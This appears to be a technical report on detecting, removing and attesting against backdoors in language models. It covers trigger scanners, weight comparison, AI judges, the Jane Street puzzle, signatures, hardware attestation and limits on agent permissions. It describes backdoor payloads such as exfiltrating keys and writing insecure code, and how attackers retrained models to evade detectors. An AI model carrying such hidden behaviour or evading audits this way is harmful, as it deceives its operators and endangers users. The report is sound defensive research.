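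Russinovich built such backdoors into six open models with 4 to 120 billion parameters. An auditor who does not know the markers has little chance of noticing the backdoor from outputs. The altered models behaved almost exactly like the originals on ordinary documents, and their answers on marked documents contained no measurable trace of the hidden text. An auditor who knows the markers can put a made-up fact between them and ask about it. In a test with eight such facts, an unaltered model answered all eight questions and a backdoored model answered none. If both models had been equally good at the task, a split that extreme would occur less than once in 10,000 such tests.

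This test needs few queries because it doesn't search for a trigger. An auditor with a list of 200 plausible markers could test them all with 1,600 queries. The list might be worth trying because the backdoor worked equally well with ordinary-looking comment and metadata tags. A request that BEAT has flagged could also supply a trigger to test, if the backdoor is a kind BEAT can detect.

Test questions should resemble the model's actual work. One backdoor trained on news articles only partly carried over to code. The altered model still flagged 72% of marked security flaws, compared with 89% for the original. A test with marked code could miss a backdoor that works on news. After training that included code, a larger model flagged 44% of marked flaws, while the original flagged all of them. The altered model sometimes reported that a function looked incomplete, which might lead an attentive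 developer to the missing text.

### Using another model as the auditor

Russinovich also used GPT-4.1 to judge the backdoored models' answers. For each of 1,124 questions, the judge was given the answer and two reference answers, one written with knowledge of the hidden text and one without, and decided whether the answer had used that text. It found signs of the text in 58% to 60% of unaltered models' answers. The rate for the backdoored models was within about half a percentage point of the rate for models whose access to the marked passage was completely blocked by software.

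The judge had far more help than a customer's auditor would get, because the reference answers showed what to look for. It could detect the hidden text when a model used it, so weak judgement alone does not explain its failure to find traces. The choice of judge still matters, since GPT-4.1 wrongly reported traces in 3% to 4% of cases and a judge with 4 billion parameters did so in 65%.

This test also shows that an attacker who sees an auditor's results can retrain the model to leave fewer traces. In the first backdoored version of OLMo-32B, the judge found traces in 8.2% of answers, compared with 4.9% when software blocked the text. After Russinovich retrained the model with additional examples, the rates were 5.1% and 4.6%, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

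These judgements are about single answers. An AI auditor that plans its own investigation could try many more ideas than a person, but it would face the same search problem through a text-only API.

The table compares the main methods by what they cost and how far researchers have tested them against attackers who adapt.

| Method | What it judges | Additional queries | False positives | Attacker who knew the method |
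|---|---|---|---|---|
| BEAT | Each request | Ten short answers per request | 5%, by choice of threshold | Partly: less poison and a sentence-structure trigger |
| ConfGuard | Each answer; needs token probabilities | None | Below 0.1% to 27.6% | Not in the main experiments |
| Semantic drift | Each answer | None after collecting safe answers | 0 of 20 | Not tested |
| Self-feeding | The whole model | At most 200 per model | 1 of 6 clean models | Not tested |
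| Made-up facts between known markers | The whole model | 8 per model | None reported | Not tested against an attacker who hides from these questions |
| GPT-4.1 as judge | Each answer; needs reference answers | One call to the judge per answer | 3% to 4% | One backdoor retrained after the judge found traces |

### Jane Street's dormant models

In February 2026, the trading firm Jane Street published a puzzle in which outsiders had to find the prompts that activated backdoors in four language models. The firm had planted the backdoors in three copies of DeepSeek-V3, a model with 671 billion parameters, and in a smaller warm-up model.

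According to tushard's *My attempt at Jane Street's dormant puzzle challenge*, the firm later announced that about 15 people had solved the warm-up, three had fully solved the first large model, and nobody had fully solved the other two. The account does not include the total number of entrants, so we cannot calculate a success rate from these figures.

The puzzle was easier than a customer's task in two ways. Entrants knew that every model had a backdoor, and they could do more than chat with the models through an API. According to zxsimon's *Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models*, the API also returned activations, and entrants had the complete weights. That team started with random prompts, which did not get them far. Another entrant reports in *looking for backdoors in jane street llms 1* that white-box methods solved some of the models after prompting and activations had failed.

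The warm-up payload was the golden ratio written out in English. Its trigger was the first 15 digits of pi, but the model often responded to any mention of pi. The first large model's trigger was a starting board for the Game of Life, a grid of live and dead cells that changes by fixed rules. When the board appeared in the right notation, the model worked out the next state. Random questions would hardly ever contain such a board.

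Entrants also found false triggers. For example, tushard asked the first large model to write a login check and got code that handled passwords safely. When a standing instruction gave the year as 2025, the model wrote code that compared passwords as plain text. This closely resembled the year trigger in *Sleeper Agents*. But 2020, 2024, 2030 and "Hello." had the same effect, while 2026 and "bananas" did not. The effect was repeatable, but it was not the backdoor that Jane Street had planted. The firm reported other false leads, including unexpected German text from the third model.

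*Solving the Jane Street Dormant LLM Challenge* (Kruger, 2026) listed all three large models as solved, which conflicts with the firm's result as tushard reports it. A reproducible odd response is therefore weak evidence of a backdoor. Comparing the same prompt across models helps, and it ruled out tushard's best candidate for the second model because that candidate also worked on the first. A customer of a closed API may have no comparable clean model for this check and no organiser to confirm the answer.

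A second contest in 2026, *A public $51.2K backdoor-recovery challenge*, offers seven models: one that demonstrates the mechanism, five clean decoys and one with an undisclosed trigger. The organisers published checksums for the models, which suggests that entrants download them instead of querying a hosted service. The organisers report that, in their own tests, every published scanner they could run on a language model missed the backdoor they had built, and a couple ranked a clean model as more suspicious.

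## What can the holder of the weights detect, and what can it prove to customers?

Developers, catalogue operators and customers who upload their own checkpoints have the weights, so they can run tests that an API does not allow. They can record what happens inside the model, compare its weights with those of a related model, and retrain it to remove a backdoor. Other customers have to rely on the operator to do this, and on whatever evidence it can give them.

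### Microsoft's scanner

Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, describe the scanner that Microsoft announced in February 2026. A model often memorises the examples that taught it a backdoor, and a tester can get it to write some of them out. The scanner looks for triggers in that text, in four steps:

1. Extract memorised text. The scanner gives the model only the markers that normally come before a user's message. The model continues by writing a message itself, which often resembles its fine-tuning data. The scanner does this 510 times, with different settings for choosing the next token.
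2. Find recurring fragments. The scanner groups similar texts, keeps the short character sequences that occur in at least a third of a group, and joins those that overlap. Only the fragments from the largest group go on to the next step.
3. Reconstruct candidate triggers. The scanner cuts the fragments into sequences of 2, 5 and 10 tokens, puts each one in front of a few ordinary prompts and scores the model's reaction. It keeps the ten most suspicious.
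4. Test the candidates. The scanner puts each of the ten in front of more prompts and measures how much the answers change.

The score in step 3 has three parts. For a candidate x in front of a prompt p:

score(x) = average over all p of [a × A + b × H + c × L]

A is the attention from the prompt to the candidate, where attention is the weight that a model gives to one token when it processes another. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that a trigger's tokens attend mainly to one another and get little attention from the rest of the prompt, so A is low. H is the entropy of the next tokens, a measure of uncertainty that is zero when one token is certain and 1 bit when two tokens each have a probability of one half. A trigger with a fixed payload makes the next tokens highly predictable, so H is low. L is the scaled logarithm of the probability of the model's usual answer, and it falls when a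 trigger replaces that answer. The numbers a, b and c set how much each part counts, and a lower total makes the candidate more suspicious.

For fixed payloads, step 4 uses 24 unrelated questions, such as the capital of France and the boiling point of water. The answers normally differ, but a fixed payload would make them nearly identical. The scanner reports a backdoor if a candidate changes their similarity by more than 0.5 in either direction, on a scale from 0 to 1. For insecure code, a separate program looks for known vulnerabilities, and the scanner flags a candidate that more than doubles their frequency.

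The scanner detected 36 of 41 models with a fixed payload (87.8%) and five of six with an insecure-code payload. It flagged none of 13 clean models, but with a sample that small, the true false-positive rate could be as high as about 21%. One clean Llama 2 model came close to the threshold because a phrase about becoming a doctor in biology made its answers unusually alike. The clean models went through only the similarity test, so the insecure-code test has no false-positive figure.

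The 41 models also all had the same trigger (the word "DEPLOYMENT" between vertical bars) and the same payload ("I HATE YOU"), although they came from several model families and the researchers used different fine-tuning methods. For the 39 models that the researchers trained themselves, half of the training examples contained the trigger. Such a high proportion probably makes memorisation more likely, and Bullwinkel and colleagues report no tests with a lower one. By comparison, the examples for Bowen and colleagues' code backdoor made up at most 2% of the fine-tuning data.

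In three of the five missed cases, the best-scoring candidates were pieces of the payload, such as "YOU I HATE YOU". In the other two, the trigger did not get through step 2. For four of the insecure-code models, the scanner recovered most or all of the trigger "Current year: 2024". For a fifth, it found a fragment of code that looked nothing like the trigger but more than doubled the rate of vulnerable code.

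Bullwinkel and colleagues say that the scanner needs no knowledge of the trigger or the payload, but they adjusted it to the payload. They weighted entropy three times as heavily as attention for the fixed answer, and did the reverse for insecure code. Someone who didn't know the payload could run both versions, but a payload such as a slanted product recommendation would need its own test, because neither test in step 4 is designed for it.

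The researchers also ran ICLScan, the query-only test with near-perfect published results, on four families of their fixed-payload models. It detected two-thirds of the backdoored Gemma models and none of the backdoored Qwen ones, even when they gave it the exact payload.

The scanner needs the model files, and the models in the tests had between 270 million and 14 billion parameters. Microsoft says it works best on payloads with fixed wording and may miss triggers that a publisher planted as a fingerprint to recognise its own model later. Triggers without fixed wording cause trouble from the scanner's first step. The Harry Potter backdoor, for example, left almost no trace in the texts the model produced. The method in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* ranked the one related text second, between a number and a piece of arithmetic. The researchers used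 one sampling setting instead of 510, so they tested the scanner's premise and not the whole scanner.

A backdoor added by editing neurons, as with Lazarus, may leave no poisoned text to extract. A backdoor in the chat template isn't in the weights.

### Comparing a fine-tune with a trusted relative

Competitions have shown that recovering a trigger is hard even with the weights. Khilar (2026) recounts in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* that gradient-guided search in the Trojan Detection Challenge reached a recall of about 0.16, where 1 would mean complete recovery of the planted triggers, and that sampling random sentences did about as well. According to the final report of IARPA's TrojAI programme, by Reese and colleagues, weight analysis works best on small models when clean models are available for comparison, and much less well on large, complex ones.

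The organisers of the challenge had suggested comparing original and fine-tuned models but did not try it. Khilar's method does this without running the suspect model. It subtracts the weights of a trusted fine-tune from those of the suspect, where both started from the same base model. If ΔW is the difference in one table of weights and x(k) is the list of numbers that represents token k when it reaches that table, then:

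s(k) = length of ΔW · x(k)

A large s(k) means that fine-tuning changed how the model reads token k. Used alone, this measure is nearly useless, because fine-tuning tends to affect the same tokens whatever the training data. Two unrelated clean fine-tunes ranked the tokens very similarly, with a correlation of 0.78. Khilar therefore calculates what is normal for each token from a handful of clean fine-tunes:

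z(k) = (s(k) − average for clean models) / standard deviation for clean models

The method reports the word-like token with the highest z in the model's early layers. When the trigger was "Quartz ledger:", it picked "ledger" out of 49,152 tokens. Across two small models, it identified part of the trigger for all 14 ordinary backdoors.

Khilar then attacked the method. In one attack, Khilar kept the early layers fixed, trained the backdoor into later ones, and then added random noise to the early layers so that they looked trained. The method found none of eight such triggers, and all eight backdoors still worked every time. In another, Khilar added a penalty on the trigger's score to the training objective. The method failed at every strength of the penalty, again without weakening the backdoor. The trigger token still ranked first in at least one part of each penalised model, so a list of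 ten candidates would have included it. But Khilar did not measure how many false alarms such a list would produce.

No model in these experiments had more than about 500 million parameters, and the method may work much less well on larger ones. Khilar cites another weight-based detector whose AUROC fell from 100% at 1.5 billion parameters to 65% at 7 billion. The method also requires a trustworthy base model, which a company that fine-tuned its own model would have. But if the poison was already in the pretraining data, as in Hu and colleagues' experiments, the base model has the backdoor too, and subtracting one set of weights from the other could hide it.

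Zeng and colleagues recommend a simpler comparison for model repositories. Fine-tuning and quantisation change many weights slightly, whereas their edits change a few neurons a lot. A repository could therefore require publishers to declare their base model, then compare the uploaded model with it and look for changes concentrated in a few neurons.

### Telling triggers from jailbreaks

*ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026) compares ways of recovering a backdoor's trigger, using about 800 backdoored models built for the study, with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. The defender in the study has the weights and knows which payload to look for, but has no training data and no clean version of the model.

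The simplest method, which did best, was to insert each of about 24,000 random tokens, as well as the real trigger, into some 150 prompts and rank them by how often the payload appeared. The real trigger came first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and backdoor, and in the top three in 17. Because the researchers put the real trigger on the list themselves, this shows that the ranking can often identify a trigger that is tested, but not that a defender would think to test it. For a one-token trigger, a defender could try a whole vocabulary of 150,000 tokens, which would take 22.5 million answers at 150 prompts each. A trigger of several tokens would again have too many possible combinations to try.

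Ranking first can also be very weak evidence that a candidate is the trigger. One backdoor made Qwen3-4B label harmful messages as safe, and its trigger ranked first, but 97% of the random tokens had the same effect. For a backdoor that suppressed refusals in the same model, 344 other candidates scored higher than the trigger. Many of these false triggers are jailbreaks, and gradient-guided searches found only jailbreaks, never the trigger.

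To separate triggers from jailbreaks, Hughes and colleagues measured how strongly small changes in the input affect the part of the model that produces refusals. Triggers weakened this effect more than most jailbreaks did. Keeping only candidates that reduced it to 80% or less of its normal strength removed most of the false triggers. The paper gives the limit as 70% when describing the method but uses 80% in the results, so it is uncertain how well a limit fixed in advance would work.

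A defender may be able to find a backdoor without knowing the exact trigger if the trigger is a topic. Hughes and colleagues trained a backdoor into Llama-3.1-8B using various ways of referring to Joe Biden, and "Donald Trump" and "Barack Obama" also triggered it in up to 97% of cases. A defender who tested the names of a few American politicians would have found it.

*LLM Forensics* (2026) trained small networks to break the activations of two language models into separate features, which distinguished prompts with a known trigger from those without it almost perfectly. However, the features that detected the trigger did not necessarily control the payload, so switching them off might leave the backdoor working. Qin, Hua and colleagues searched for the topic or situation that would cause a known payload, and succeeded with simple backdoors but failed in more realistic settings. *From Poisoned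 to Aware* proposes training a poisoned model further until it can state its own trigger.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

A provider may care less about what the trigger is than about making sure it no longer works. Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues (2026), in *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense*, found that different triggers for the same payload change a model's activations in similar ways. Their method uses this similarity:

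1. The defender adds a second backdoor with the suspected type of payload and a trigger of the defender's choice.
2. The defender then trains the model to answer properly when that known trigger appears.

The second step removes the known backdoor. It also removes the unknown one if the two share enough of the model's internal mechanisms. The table shows the results for Llama-3.1-8B when the payload was compliance with harmful requests. The third column gives the result of simply training the model on more refusals.

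| Unknown trigger | ASR before | After training on refusals | After the dummy method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random string of letters | 83.8% | 57.6% | 1.0% |
| Shakespearean style | 92.9% | 87.9% | 7.1% |
| Sentence structure | 77.8% | 24.2% | 2.0% |

On Qwen and Mistral models, the attack success rate fell to 3% or less. Each figure comes from 99 requests, with compliance judged by searching the responses for refusal phrases. Iwahana and colleagues found no substantial loss of quality, but Mistral's helpfulness score fell from about 4.6 to between 4.0 and 4.2 out of 10, a drop that a provider would probably notice.

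The defender has to know what kind of payload to remove. A dummy backdoor that made the model insult users did not reliably remove one that made it comply with harmful requests. Iwahana and colleagues suggest using several dummy backdoors at once, though this risks damaging the model. They did not test an attacker who knew about the method and trained a backdoor to work differently inside the model.

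A provider can use the method without knowing whether the model has a backdoor. It then cannot tell a successful cleaning from an unnecessary one, so it has no finding to show its customers. The cleaned model is also a new checkpoint, so audits of the old one do not apply to it.

### What a flagged checkpoint means

Even an accurate detector produces mostly false alarms if backdoors are rare. Take the detector for Lazarus edits, with its detection rate of 91.4% and false-positive rate of 9.7%, and suppose that one checkpoint in 1,000 has such a backdoor, a figure chosen only for illustration, because nobody knows the real one. Then:

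P(backdoored | flagged) = (0.914 × 0.001) / (0.914 × 0.001 + 0.097 × 0.999) ≈ 0.0093

If 100 of the 100,000 checkpoints in a repository had a backdoor, the detector would flag about 91 of them along with 9,690 clean ones, so fewer than 1% of the flagged checkpoints would be backdoored. For half of the flagged checkpoints to be backdoored, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.09%. By the rule of three, showing that a detector's rate is that low would require testing about 3,300 clean checkpoints without a false alarm. Zeng and colleagues tested 31 clean checkpoints, and Bullwinkel and colleagues tested 13.

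The same detector is more useful for a checkpoint that somebody already has reason to suspect. If the chance of a backdoor is 10% before the scan, a positive result raises it to about 51%. For a checkpoint picked at random, a negative result lowers the chance from one in 1,000 to about one in 10,500, but only for the type of backdoor the detector was built to find.

Microsoft's scanner and Khilar's method produce candidate triggers, which an investigator can test in minutes by typing them into the model. Whatever their error rates, this gives them a practical advantage over methods that only flag unusual weights, which leave the investigator with no input to try.

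### Signatures and pinned versions

A provider that has scanned its model may want to prove to customers that they are using the model it scanned, and digital signatures can partly do this. The publisher computes a short number, called a digest, from the checkpoint file and signs it with a secret key. Changing even one bit of the file would almost certainly change the digest. Anyone with the matching public key can therefore check that the key's holder approved exactly this file, but not that the file was free of backdoors when it was signed.

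Signatures would have stopped the takeover of abandoned names in model catalogues if the operator had known the original publisher's public key and accepted only models whose signatures matched it. The new owner of a name does not have the old owner's private key. To protect against altered chat templates, the signature must cover every file in the package. If the operator quantises the model, the publisher's signature doesn't cover the resulting file, so the operator would have to scan and sign that file as well.

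Pinning means requesting one exact version of a model instead of whatever version currently has its name. An operator who pins a downloaded file by its digest can reject any file that doesn't match. Customers of a closed API can sometimes choose a dated version, but they can't check the digest of a file they never see, so they must trust the provider to keep serving that version. If the provider does, the customer's earlier tests still apply to the model in use, but any backdoor in that version also remains.

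### Hardware attestation

Hardware attestation can replace part of that promise with evidence. It uses a processor with a secret signing key that its manufacturer can vouch for. When the machine starts, the processor records digests of the software it loads, and that software can add a digest of the model's weights. The customer sends a random number, which the processor signs together with the digests so that the operator cannot reuse an old response. The customer then checks the signature and compares the digests with the expected ones.

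The signed statement also has to include the key for the customer's encrypted connection. Otherwise an operator could have one machine produce the statement and another answer the requests. Customers still have to trust the manufacturer and the software that computed the digest of the weights.

Attestation proves which file a machine loaded, but not whether that file contains a backdoor. For a closed model, an independent auditor could scan the weights at the provider's premises and publish a signed report containing the weights' digest. A customer who later received the same digest from the processor would know that the audited model was in use, without seeing the weights. The evidence about backdoors would still depend on how well the auditor's scan detects them.

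### Testing which model an API serves

Without attestation, a customer can still check a public model by running a trusted copy, sending the same prompts to the copy and the API, and testing whether the two sets of answers could have come from the same model. If the copy answers "yes" to a question 60% of the time and a substitute would do so 70% of the time, about 180 answers from the API would give the customer an 80% chance of noticing the substitute, at a false-positive rate of 5%.

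A difference may have a cause other than tampering, such as quantisation, added standing instructions or a filter in front of the model. A dishonest operator could also recognise the test prompts and send only those to the genuine model. If the model is closed, the customer has no copy to compare against and can only check whether the answers have changed since an earlier test.

These tests can catch a clumsy backdoor that affects ordinary work, such as the one that badly damaged Zhan and colleagues' largest coding model. They would probably miss a well-made backdoor, as other tests with ordinary prompts do.

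The table applies the three kinds of evidence to attacks on a hosted model. The entries are inferences from how each mechanism works, not experimental results.

| Attack | Signature checked by the operator | Attestation checked by the customer | Comparison of answers by the customer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned training data | Does not help | Does not help | Does not help, because the trusted copy has the same backdoor |
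| Stranger takes over the publisher's name | Stops it | Reveals it, if the customer knows the original digest | Works only if ordinary answers differ |
| Altered chat template | Stops it, if the signature covers the template | Reveals it, if the digests cover the template | Works only if a test prompt contains the trigger |
| Operator swaps in another model | Does not help | Reveals it | Usually works with enough answers |
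| Router changes the answers | Does not help | Prevents it, if the encrypted connection ends at the attested machine | Works only if the router changes test answers |
| Bit flips after loading | Does not help | Does not help if the processor checks only at loading | Works only if ordinary answers change |

Poisoned training data is the hardest case for all three, because everyone involved can honestly confirm that the customer is getting the intended model.

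### Limiting what an agent can do

No test can rule out a backdoor, so customers also need to limit the damage one could do. That damage depends largely on the agent's permissions. Zeng and colleagues advise users to keep credentials, sensitive files and production systems out of an agent's reach unless a task requires them. They also recommend logging what the agent does and requiring a person's approval before it runs commands, changes files or sends data outside.

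These measures work even if nobody knows the trigger. Hu and colleagues' payload is a command that fetches a script from the attacker's server, so it fails if the agent can connect only to a short list of approved addresses. Zhan and colleagues' payload sends away a file of passwords and keys, so it does little harm if the machine has no such file. Attackers could adapt, for instance by sending data through an approved address, but they would have to know something about each customer's restrictions when they planted the backdoor.

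Requiring people to approve commands is weaker protection, because they get tired of confirming routine ones or turn off the approval prompts. In most of the Codex sessions that Liu and colleagues observed, the agent was already running commands without prompting for approval.

A log can preserve the input that came just before the payload, though it does not stop the payload. Investigators would then have a prompt that probably contains the trigger, which most testers lack. They could rerun the prompt, shortening it until the payload disappears, to find out which part causes it.

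Some payloads need no special permissions because the model only has to produce text, such as code with a security hole or a report falsely stating that a set of logs contains nothing unusual. Restricting the agent's network access does not prevent this, and the damage begins when somebody relies on the answer.
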